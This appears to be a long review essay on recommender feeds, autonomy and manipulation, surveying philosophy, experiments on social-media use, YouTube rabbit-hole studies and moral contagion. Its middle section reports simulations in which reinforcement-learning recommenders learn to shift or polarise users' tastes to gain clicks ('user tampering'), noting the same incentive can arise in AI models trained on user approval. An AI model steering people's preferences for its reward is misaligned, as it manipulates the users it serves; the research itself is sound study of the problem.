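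In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked Instagram and TikTok users who wanted their app gone why they stayed. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users named. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people should be able to give up without losing friends, and found no trap. Users wanted to keep their maps even if everyone else lost them too, which suggests that the method itself does not produce negative values.

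Users who liked the apps most may have declined to take part in the study. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to participate, and the main analysis included 371 and 235 of them. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. The Instagram result is also modest, since fewer than half of its users would pay anything. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea.

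Students thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would really happen. Their doubt probably did not cause the effect, because those who thought the deactivation was more likely valued the app's existence even less. However, the experiment concerns whole platforms, and an Instagram with a chronological feed might leave non-users out just as much.

### How far to trust what people say

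Stated preferences also have problems, some of which appear in the same studies. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a month without the app on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The order reverses for Instagram, with 46% willing to pay and 57% preferring a world without it. These answers need not contradict each other, because a month's break is different from permanent abolition, but critics can selectively cite whichever figure is larger.

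Participants in the X study also misjudged their own feeds. They thought the ranking amplified values slightly in line with their own, but on average it did the opposite. Milli and colleagues point out that users could still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflecting on them.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that ranked by clicks or immediate enjoyment would have chosen the recommendations that left people less willing to come back.

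This result favours asking people what they want, but their judgments on reflection can also be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which no data on behaviour could confirm. Someone who laughs at videos all evening and then thinks she should have read a novel may have lost something she cared about, or she may just feel guilty about an evening she enjoyed.

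## In what sense do feeds harm autonomy?

Someone who resolves to go to bed early but stays up until two with a detective novel may regret it in the morning, but few would say that the novelist damaged her autonomy. Philosophers who object to feeds therefore have to explain how losing an hour to scrolling is different. Several of their explanations depend on disputed claims about attention, habit or mental health.

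Suppose Ruth opens Instagram at nine in the evening to answer a message from her brother. The reply takes a minute, but at ten she is still scrolling and has not practised the piano, as she had meant to.

### Distraction from one's own goals

James Williams worked at Google before he took up philosophy at Oxford. Williams, in *Extracts from Stand Out of Our Light*, taken from the prize entry that became his 2018 book, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

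1. An autonomous person directs her attention towards goals of her own.
2. Platforms have goals for her, such as a longer visit, which may differ from hers.
3. Platforms exploit psychological weaknesses, so that her impulses win out over her intentions.
4. Platforms therefore weaken her control over her own life.

In *Stand Out of Our Light*, Williams describes three kinds of distraction and names the chapter on each after a kind of light. The "spotlight" is the attention Ruth needs to do what she planned tonight. The "starlight" is her sense of her longer-term goals, which she loses if most evenings go the same way and she never learns to play. The "daylight" is her ability to reflect and regulate herself, which she needs to work out which goals are worth having. Williams argues that people who call all this mere distraction overlook damage to the will itself.

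Each kind of harm needs its own evidence. The first requires only that people scroll more than they would choose to, and the experiment with time limits supports this for the average user. The second requires that the extra scrolling take time from things people care about. If Ruth would otherwise have watched television, Instagram has not kept her from a piano lesson. The evidence for the third is weakest, since most participants in that experiment set themselves limits and kept them, so they could evidently still reflect on their habits.

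A common objection is that every medium selects what to show, so if selection and self-interest were enough to harm autonomy, *The New York Sun* would have harmed it too. Feeds, unlike the *Sun*, are personalised, and *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (Castro and Pham, 2020) adds that they are hard to get away from. Talk radio also makes money by keeping listeners engaged, but listeners can turn it off, and the next station has no record of what they were just listening to. A phone is harder to turn off because people need it for work and to reach their friends.

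These are differences of degree, but they make a feed more likely to find and use a particular person's weaknesses. They don't show that it is wrong for a feed to select posts. Ruth follows more accounts than she could read, so she needs some filter, and a feed that put her brother's news first would help her do what she came to do.

### A duty to protect one's own agency

Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro base their argument on the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant, who held that the human capacity to set ends and pursue them through reason has a special worth, and that people must respect it in themselves as well as in others. They add the empirical premise that smartphones can erode this capacity by weakening attention, memory and the ability to wait for a reward. They conclude that people have a duty to be "digital minimalists", who use their devices deliberately and don't let them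 get in the way of their ends.

On this account, Ruth may have neglected a duty to herself that evening, even if she enjoyed every minute. But Kantians call this kind of duty imperfect, meaning that she has latitude in how she fulfils it, so one evening of scrolling does not by itself violate it. She would fail in the duty if she never thought about how she wants to use her phone.

The empirical premise is hard to establish. Much of the evidence linking phones to poor concentration or impatience is correlational, and impatient people may use their phones more. Experiments show that notifications disrupt people's work, but they don't test the ranking of posts. If the premise were false, Ruth would still have a duty to protect her agency, but phones would not be a special threat to it.

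The account may also seem to blame Ruth for what a company did to her. Aylsworth and Castro answer that people also have a duty to help others use technology deliberately, and that societies have a collective duty to do so.

### Do platforms hijack attention?

White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, argues that all the critics discussed so far rely on a mistaken psychology. He reconstructs their shared reasoning as "the control argument":

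1. Some stimuli capture attention automatically.
2. People cannot prevent this from happening.
3. Persuasive design captures users' attention in this way, and so controls it.
4. A sustained loss of control over attention is harmful.
5. Platforms therefore harm people by making them lose control of their attention.

The argument depends on a sharp division between "top-down" attention, which people direct by their goals, and "bottom-up" attention, which sudden or striking things grab. Psychologists now recognise influences that fit neither category, such as emotion, motivation and past rewards. Ruth may look at the red badge on her phone because earlier badges brought news from friends. If so, her own history and interests help explain why she looked, and it is misleading to say that the badge hijacked her.

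White also rejects the theory, which he finds in Williams, that each temptation drains a limited supply of willpower. Psychologists who proposed that this resource was glucose turned out to be wrong, and the theory neglects people's motives. He thinks comparisons with heroin have a similar fault, since they suggest that users would stop if they could. If users had no control, it would make no sense to criticise a parent who stares at a phone while a child waits for an answer.

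His other evidence comes from advertising. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are fraudulent or accidental. In a 2009 study, some 8% of users produced 85% of the clicks. When banner advertisements appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, whereas fewer than 1% do now. These figures are evidence against the idea that platforms can make people buy whatever they advertise, but we can learn little from them about scrolling, because Ruth can ignore every advertisement and still lose an hour to the posts between them.

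The objection refutes the claim that Ruth could not have stopped, but it does less damage to the claim that Instagram's design made stopping harder. In the time-limit experiment, people used the apps less when they could decide a day ahead, so they had some control over their use, but less in the moment than they wanted. Williams can make most of his case with the weaker claim, though he would have to stop describing self-regulation as impossible.

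White prefers to explain the harm by what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A person starts with rich and rather vague values, encounters a simple numerical version of them, and begins to use the number to guide her decisions. For example, someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about steps. If she stops paying attention to anything the number leaves out, she is unlikely to notice what is missing, and value collapse follows.

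Suppose Ruth posts recordings of her piano playing. At first she wants to play well and meet other pianists. The likes give her a clear score, so she starts choosing pieces that get more of them, and eventually stops listening to music that wouldn't get many. Her reasons for playing have become poorer, even though nobody has taken control of her attention.

The best experimental support for value collapse is indirect. Participants in a 2011 study learned to associate a colour with winning money. When the colour later appeared in a different task, it slowed them down even though it was irrelevant. White admits that the study blurs the difference between a reward and a value, and that a laboratory task is not much like a platform. The study shows that rewards can redirect attention, but not that likes replace what people care about. Value collapse also seems a better explanation for people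 who post than for Ruth, who only scrolled that evening.

### Being oneself on a feed

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, asks how recommender systems affect people's ability to be authentic. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting another video, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. If Ruth wants another video but wishes she didn't, and she acts on the first desire, there is a sense in which she is not being herself. Brown calls agreement between the two levels "volitional alignment".

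Brown argues that recommenders work against this alignment by design, because they learn from behaviour, which doesn't reveal what people endorse, just as the nearly empty bowl of potato chips didn't. If Ruth stops at a video for twelve seconds, she may be watching because she hates it, or she may have looked away to talk to someone.

The conclusion is stronger than this reasoning supports. If behaviour carried no information about second-order desires, a feed based on it would satisfy them about as often as it frustrated them. To show that feeds work against those desires, he needs evidence that people would generally rather not want the posts that hold their attention. The study of values on X provides some, but it also found that users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, so some behaviour is informative. How far a recommender frustrates Ruth's second-order desires depends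 on which signals the company uses and how heavily it weights them.

Treating second-order desires as a person's true self also raises a problem. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, cites a standard example of a wife who has learned to put her husband's wishes before her own and sincerely approves of doing so. Her desires agree with one another, but many philosophers would hesitate to call her autonomous. Ruth's desires would agree too if she came to approve of scrolling every night because everyone in her feed did it. Whether recommenders change what people want is a separate empirical question.

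Brown also thinks feeds can help people be themselves, because authenticity requires self-understanding as well as alignment. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Perhaps Ruth spent most of her hour watching videos about restoring old pianos, and discovered that this interests her more than playing. The feed would then have distracted her from her plan for the evening, but also helped her form a better one.

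The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let an algorithm tell them about their own minds fail to do something they should do themselves. Brown accepts this about someone who defers without thinking. House, however, treated her recommendations as raising a question, which she then answered herself.

A more practical danger is that people misread why they see what they see. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives, but the system had chosen the posts mainly because of her neighbourhood. Brown wants recommendations to be explained and users to have more control over them. He recognises that more control has a drawback, since House would probably never have asked for the playlist that surprised her.

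*Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024), by Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, argues that recommenders could in principle strengthen moral agency by helping people sort through a surplus of information and notice what matters morally, but that the systems companies have built so far tend to interfere with it.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many critics say that platforms manipulate people. On the standard philosophical accounts, manipulation must be intentional. According to Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards that the manipulator himself accepts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence over someone's decisions that the influencer deliberately hides.

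Far too much would count as manipulation if it did not require intention. If Ruth's brother invites her to a concert on an evening when she feels lonely, she may accept for poor reasons. But he has not manipulated her, because he did not know how she felt.

It is less clear who intended Ruth to scroll for an hour. Graff considers whether it was the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and a company's carefully drafted public statements are poor evidence that it does. Employees may each work on a small part of the system, so that none of them intends or even foresees the overall effect. Few philosophers would want their argument to depend on the algorithm having intentions.

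In some cases, though, there is evidence of intention. Castro and Pham quote Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who recalled that its developers set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible, and knowingly exploited "a vulnerability in human psychology". Parker said this years later, after he had left. If he was right, Facebook's early designers had something close to the required intention, but his account doesn't establish the intention behind every later change to the ranking.

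Another approach is to ask why the influence exists. Pepp and co-authors propose that a feature manipulates people only if it exists partly because it tends to influence them in a certain way. The brother's invitation does not meet this condition, because he would have sent it however Ruth felt. A feed can meet it if the system shows her certain posts because similar posts kept similar people watching.

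This condition seems easier to apply than Graff thinks. Graff's objection is that nobody can fully explain the output of a neural network. Even if engineers can't explain why Ruth saw a particular video, they know what they trained the system to predict, and they may have kept it because tests showed that people stayed longer.

Under Graff's own proposal, the "autonomy risk view", influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. The influencer's intentions are irrelevant on this view. Graff compares it to negligence. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them even if he meant no harm and none of them falls ill. Graff takes no position on whether to call such influence manipulation.

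On this view, autonomous people can act for good reasons, and the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments. Influence can undermine either condition by creating difficult circumstances or by weakening the person's abilities. For Ruth, the four possibilities might look like this:

| | Acting for good reasons | Acting for her own reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficult circumstances** | A false health video persuades her to stop taking a medicine | Pictures of friends at parties make her feel left out, so she goes out instead of practising |
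| **Weakened abilities** | She becomes worse at concentrating on evidence | Comparing herself with others lowers her self-esteem, and she gives up plans more easily |

The right-hand column shows how someone can lose autonomy while acting sensibly. Going out with friends is a good thing to do, and one missed practice hardly matters. But if Ruth repeatedly chooses how to spend her evenings based on passing moods, her life will reflect her commitments less than it could. A recommender may produce such a mood, or detect one and show her posts that appeal to it. Graff cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, which stated that the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.

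Graff's view requires evidence of a risk to autonomy, but not proof that Ruth herself lost any. Researchers identified the risk from asbestos by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not. Graff needs a similar comparison showing that people are generally better able to exercise autonomy when algorithms are not curating what they see. He offers plausible mechanisms and examples, which he describes as mostly illustrative, and he acknowledges that the findings on self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. His view therefore depends on a question that researchers could answer but largely have not, rather than on a company's state of mind.

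### Is the market itself objectionable?

Castro and Pham turn from the individual user to the trade in attention. The philosopher Debra Satz calls a market noxious when it is toxic to important human values, and gives four tests for identifying one. A sufficiently bad result on any of them can be enough. They argue that the attention economy does badly on all four:

| Test | Some of their evidence | Limitation |
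|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to individuals | Teenagers who spend three or more hours a day on electronic devices are 35% more likely to have a suicide risk factor | A correlation, and it covers all devices |
| Harm to society | Like-minded groups grew more extreme after discussing politics; some terrorists were active on the forum 8chan | Neither example involves a personalised feed |
| Weakened agency | A popular design guide teaches companies to build habits with notifications and unpredictable rewards | It shows what designers attempt, not how well it works |
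| Exploited vulnerability | In 2015, 97% of American 12th-graders used social media | Near-universal use does not prove that people have no alternative |

They also cite a trial in which people randomly assigned to quit Facebook for a week became more satisfied with their lives. The trial is better evidence of causation than the survey of teenagers, but it tested quitting the whole platform rather than just the feed, and it lasted only a week.

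The test of vulnerability fits Ruth's case best, since she opened Instagram only because her brother had written to her there. Sebastian Watzl, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, similarly objects that people now often have to meet their basic need for social contact in places that private companies run for profit. Someone who goes online to see a friend may also come away wanting to buy a jacket.

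This objection depends on few psychological claims, and would still apply if Ruth had closed the app after a minute. But it does depend on her having no good alternative, and she could presumably have phoned her brother. The lack of an alternative is much more plausible for a student whose whole year group organises its social life on one app.

*The attention market* (2026) argues that companies in such a market trade in an ability to influence people's attention, and compares this, with some reservations, to the labour market. The comparison is helpful because employers direct other people's work, which is not wrong in itself. Whether it is wrong depends on whether the workers agreed to the terms, understood them and can go home at the end of the day. Ruth agreed to see advertisements in return for free messages, but not to an hour of them.

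Advertising has weak results, so advertisers may be buying less influence over purchases than they think. The platform can still influence what Ruth looks at, which is enough to create a market for that influence.

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, regard attention as a common good that companies are over-exploiting, and propose a tax on capturing it. A user's attention belongs to her and not to the public, but to the companies competing for it, her evening is like a fishery that anyone may enter. Each company takes a few minutes and has little reason to leave her any, because a rival would take them. Together they might harm her, even if no single company takes enough to do so.

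### Protecting people from their own choices

Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, also considers the attention economy a noxious market, partly because it fails to respect the boundary between commercial and non-commercial parts of life. Campbell proposes coercive paternalism (restricting people's actions for their own good) as a remedy, and considers it better than nudges or reliance on "social antibodies".

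If Ruth thought it over and decided that she preferred an hour of videos to an hour of scales, a compulsory limit would override her judgment in the name of her autonomy. Many participants in the time-limit experiment also did not want to change their habits. The Kantian account does not remove this difficulty, because Kant held that others may not force people to fulfil duties of this kind to themselves. Ruth's duty to use her phone deliberately would not by itself justify compelling her to do so.

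Castro and Pham recommend labels modelled on cigarette warnings, because labels leave the decision to the user and are meant to strengthen her agency. In the most radical version, apps would show a health warning that users couldn't skip. A label helps someone who doesn't know the risk, but Ruth may know from experience how her evening will go. A time limit that she sets herself would help her more, and since it enforces her own decision, it is not paternalistic in the usual sense.

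The objection also doesn't apply to some rules that bind everyone. The students who would pay for their whole university to leave TikTok wanted something that none of them could get by leaving on their own, and they were not asking anyone to overrule them. A rule that made it possible would still impose on students who would rather stay, so its supporters would have to justify it as fair to those students and could not simply argue that it is good for them.

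## Can a recommender change what its users want?

Most arguments about autonomy are about whether feeds get in the way of what people already want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks recommenders may change the wants themselves. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can get more of them if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only learns what each user likes. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such an algorithm could get more clicks by making users more extreme. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and asks whether anyone has evidence for it.

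Russell is right only if recommendations can change people's tastes and the new tastes produce more clicks. The company must also train its system in a way that captures this effect.

### When steering a user pays

Suppose a recommender shows Ruth one video today and one tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a piano video and a 30% chance of clicking on a political one. Suppose also that seeing a political video today would make her more interested in politics and raise her chance of clicking on another tomorrow to 80%. A piano video would not change her tastes.

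| Today's video | Expected clicks today | Best available tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.5 | 0.5 (piano) | 1.0 |
| Politics | 0.3 | 0.8 (politics) | 1.1 |

A system that looks only for the next click shows her the piano video. A system that maximises the total shows her the political one, losing 0.2 of a click today to gain 0.3 tomorrow. Engineers usually build the second kind of system with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. They choose a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a later click counts compared with one now. Steering Ruth towards politics pays if:

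**0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ > 2/3**

Over a longer period, much smaller changes in taste can increase the total number of clicks. If Ruth will see 30 more videos and γ is 1, a lasting rise in her chance of clicking from 50% to 51% adds more expected clicks than are lost today.

Russell's claim is therefore too strong for a system that scores posts by immediate reactions, as Twitter's 2023 formula did. Such a system can still change what people want. If it happened to show Ruth a political video and she came to like such videos, it would record her new clicks and show her more. But nothing in its scoring favours showing her posts she is less likely to click today in order to change her tastes.

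### Simulations of the incentive

Training a system to look only one step ahead may not be enough to stop it from steering its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with a simple game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In each round, a learning program either defects, which earns it half a point more now, or cooperates, which earns it a full point more in the next round. Simple programs trained to maximise only the current reward almost always defected, as intended.

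The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated. Their own training still ignored the future, but programs that happened to cooperate often scored higher when the outer layer compared them, so it copied them.

A company may do something similar when it tests two rankings for months and keeps the one with better retention. Even if each ranking model predicts only the next click, the company could end up choosing the one that changes its users more. Krueger and colleagues did not study this case, and the effect may be weak, because the problem in their game was worse with larger populations of programs and a company can test only a limited number of rankings for months at a time.

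Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing a story made simulated users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the outer layer, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user. If the people a recommender predicts badly leave, it can become more accurate without changing anyone's mind.

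The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs between groups of users, so that no program would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation. They note that the same problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, which would include AI models trained on users' approval.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that does look ahead. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users like.

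Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender offered each simulated user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article made that user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

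With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' tastes did not respond to recommendations in this way, and the system showed them what they already preferred.

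The researchers designed the simulation so that users could be polarised, so it shows that reinforcement learning can find a way to polarise users if one exists, but not that one exists for real people. Tampering also gained the system few extra clicks. A simple rule that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best earned about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system kept learning to tamper anyway. But if tampering gained as little with real users, a company could rule it out and lose few clicks.

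### Which changes are unwanted?

Every recommender influences its users' tastes somewhat, and tastes also change without one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) proposes a way to decide which changes deserve suspicion. A company would first list some "safe shifts", changes it trusts not to be harmful, and then measure how far the shifts its recommender causes depart from them. One crude option is to treat only unchanged tastes as safe. Another is to use the changes that would occur if people saw a random selection of content, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts".

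The measure takes the items a user chose and values them twice:

**distance = sum over time of (value to the user as they now are − value to the user as they would have been)**

Suppose Ruth's feed has made her keen on political videos, and she now gets 8 points of value from them. If she would have valued the same videos at 2 after a year of random videos, the distance is 6 and the company should investigate. If she would still have valued them at 8, the distance is zero.

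Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The numbers below are total engagement, judged by three sets of tastes:

| Whose tastes judge the content | Next-step system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

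The long-run system got the most engagement, but with content that users would not have valued at all under their original tastes. The next-step system also shifted users' tastes, though less. Penalising unsafe shifts reduced the long-run system's engagement by 30%, leaving it about 8% below the next-step system. A company that already optimises for the long run would therefore lose much of its engagement by adding the penalty. The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that steering users' tastes would increase engagement.

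A random feed is also a questionable standard, since random posts from a platform full of ragebait would influence people too. The measure also counts welcome changes against the feed. For example, Ruth's feed might introduce her to piano restoration, which she comes to love but would probably never have found through random videos.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight formal accounts of what an AI system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences, and finds that each either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence with a budget for the total change over a period and a cap on the change at each step. The budget still needs a baseline to measure change from, and it would treat a new passion for astronomy the same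 as an equally large change towards believing in a conspiracy.

### Do companies optimise for the long run?

Russell's argument applies to more systems as companies optimise for goals beyond the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes growing interest in reinforcement learning for recommendations, but explains that converting an existing industrial system is costly and risky. Companies can pursue long-run goals without fully converting their systems. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix trains its recommender on signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they help predict whether members will stay.

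*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system, now running in several parts of Pinterest, that rewards recommendations for leading to longer or deeper sessions and for getting people to use the platform for things beyond their established interests. Users may well welcome new interests, but we can't tell whether they do from the improvements in engagement and retention in Pinterest's tests.

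### New tastes or newly discovered ones?

Even when people's behaviour changes for weeks, their tastes may have stayed the same. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. it ranked these videos higher for a random group of users, until each user had been shown one.

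In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign raised the treatment group's late-night use of the app by 14.75% that week and its overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, so a minority must account for nearly all of the increase.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos. The system had rarely shown such videos to some users, so it hadn't detected their interest. When these users watched a reminder, the system began recommending more celebrity content. This explanation fits the changes in what the system recommended, though app records alone can't rule out that users' tastes also changed. The example of Ruth is ambiguous in the same way. If she starts clicking on 80% of political videos, the feed may have made her interested in politics, or she may have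 been interested already.

### The YouTube rabbit hole

The best-known claim that feeds change people is about YouTube. In 2018 the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched, so videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. Researchers call this a "rabbit hole", as distinct from a "filter bubble", which only gives people more of what they already agree with.

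In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested whether recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. They took the viewing histories of 125 users, 93 of whom had watched far-right channels. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos from that history. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations, using simple rules such as always taking the top suggestion.

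On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the accounts did not drift towards extremes as they kept following recommendations. In another test, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

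This is good evidence against a rabbit hole on YouTube in early 2023, when the researchers ran the accounts. It is weak evidence about the period before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. The histories also came only from desktop computers. Automated accounts have no tastes, so the experiment couldn't test whether recommendations change them. If years of recommendations had already made someone fond of far-right videos, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would have counted that as the person's own preference.

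In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested people, running four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans on a site that looked like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four suggestions at each step took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others were offered two from each side.

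The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted suggestions than with balanced ones. Liu and colleagues scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted suggestions raised the scores of conservatives by 0.03 and of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. Trust in the media and feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

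The fourth experiment imitated a rabbit hole by showing some people increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, while others saw videos that stayed at the same level of extremity. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates' views depended somewhat on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the method could detect persuasion.

### What short experiments can rule out

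Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which Liu and colleagues point out is long for research on persuasion. The median exposure in the comparable experiments they reviewed was 101 seconds, and many such studies found clear effects. Their own results make it unlikely that one session of slanted recommendations on these topics changes the average viewer's opinions much.

These experiments can't exclude a slow effect. The first three could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, so a shift of 0.01 per session would probably go unnoticed. Fifty such sessions would move someone halfway across the scale if the effects added up, but the effects might equally fade between sessions. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on what they thought.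 That makes a large cumulative effect less plausible, although the nudges pushed people away from one-sided content rather than towards it.

The average can also hide a small, susceptible group. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. Americans tend to have settled views on guns, and may be easier to influence on subjects they have never thought about. The experiments left out personalisation, because the suggestions depended on the current video and not on each person's history. Surveys of opinion also miss other lasting changes, such as how X's ranking has changed which accounts people follow.

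Neither YouTube study tested Russell's claim directly, because neither compared systems with different training goals or measured whether users became more predictable. A platform could test it by randomly assigning people to a next-click system or a long-run one for several months, then showing both groups the same selection of videos. The shared selection would matter because, as the sleep reminders showed, a system can learn more about people whose tastes have not changed. If the long-run group's choices were still easier to predict, the system would probably have changed its users.

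## Why does outrage attract attention and spread?

A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will favour outrage only if people react to it more than to other posts. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel explain why they might with three factors: motivation, attention and design. People want to show which group they belong to, and moral and emotional posts attract their attention. Likes, share buttons and ranking strengthen both tendencies.

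Suppose Ruth sees a video of a landlord putting a family's furniture out in the snow, and shares it with a furious comment. Sharing it takes a few seconds and shows her friends what she stands for. She would rarely see anything so cruel in her own street. *Morality in the anthropocene* (2024), a review of research on online morality, notes that people feel more outrage at wrongs they learn about online than at those they witness, probably because the online ones are more extreme. The review compares such posts to fast food, which appeals to a taste for fat that once helped people survive. This would explain why people keep looking at things that upset them, though it is an analogy rather than a finding.

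### Counting moral words

The best-known evidence that moral emotion spreads comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and checked each against a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Words on both lists, such as "hate", counted as moral-emotional. The researchers then estimated how the number of retweets varied with the number of moral-emotional words, controlling for the author's follower count and whether the tweet had a link or a picture.

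Each additional moral-emotional word went with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change, or about 20% on average. The researchers call this "moral contagion". The increases multiply:

**expected retweets = retweets without such words × 1.20^(number of moral-emotional words)**

A tweet that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get 12 with one of these words and about 14 with two. For gun control and climate change, the link between these words and retweets was stronger among people who shared the author's politics.

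Moral contagion is broader than the spread of outrage, because the word lists used to measure it also include words like "compassion". In tweets about same-sex marriage, most of which were positive, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, only the negative words were associated with more sharing. People seem to share whichever moral emotion suits the subject, and in politics that is often anger.

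### Do the words cause the sharing?

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 2017 results from the original data, but got inconsistent results when they applied the same method to six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in the sets about COVID-19 and the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, with less sharing in the set about #MeToo, and with no clear difference in the other three. The COVID-19 association disappeared when they controlled for the same differences between tweets as the 2017 study had.

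Burton and colleagues then counted how often each tweet used the letters X, Y and Z. In four of the six datasets, tweets with more of these letters got more retweets. In five of the six, the letters predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did on its own. The letters themselves presumably don't make people share a tweet, so some unmeasured factor must have linked them to sharing. Such a factor could also explain the link between moral-emotional words and sharing. The researchers also showed that reasonable choices about which differences to allow for, and whether to leave out the most popular tweets, could lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

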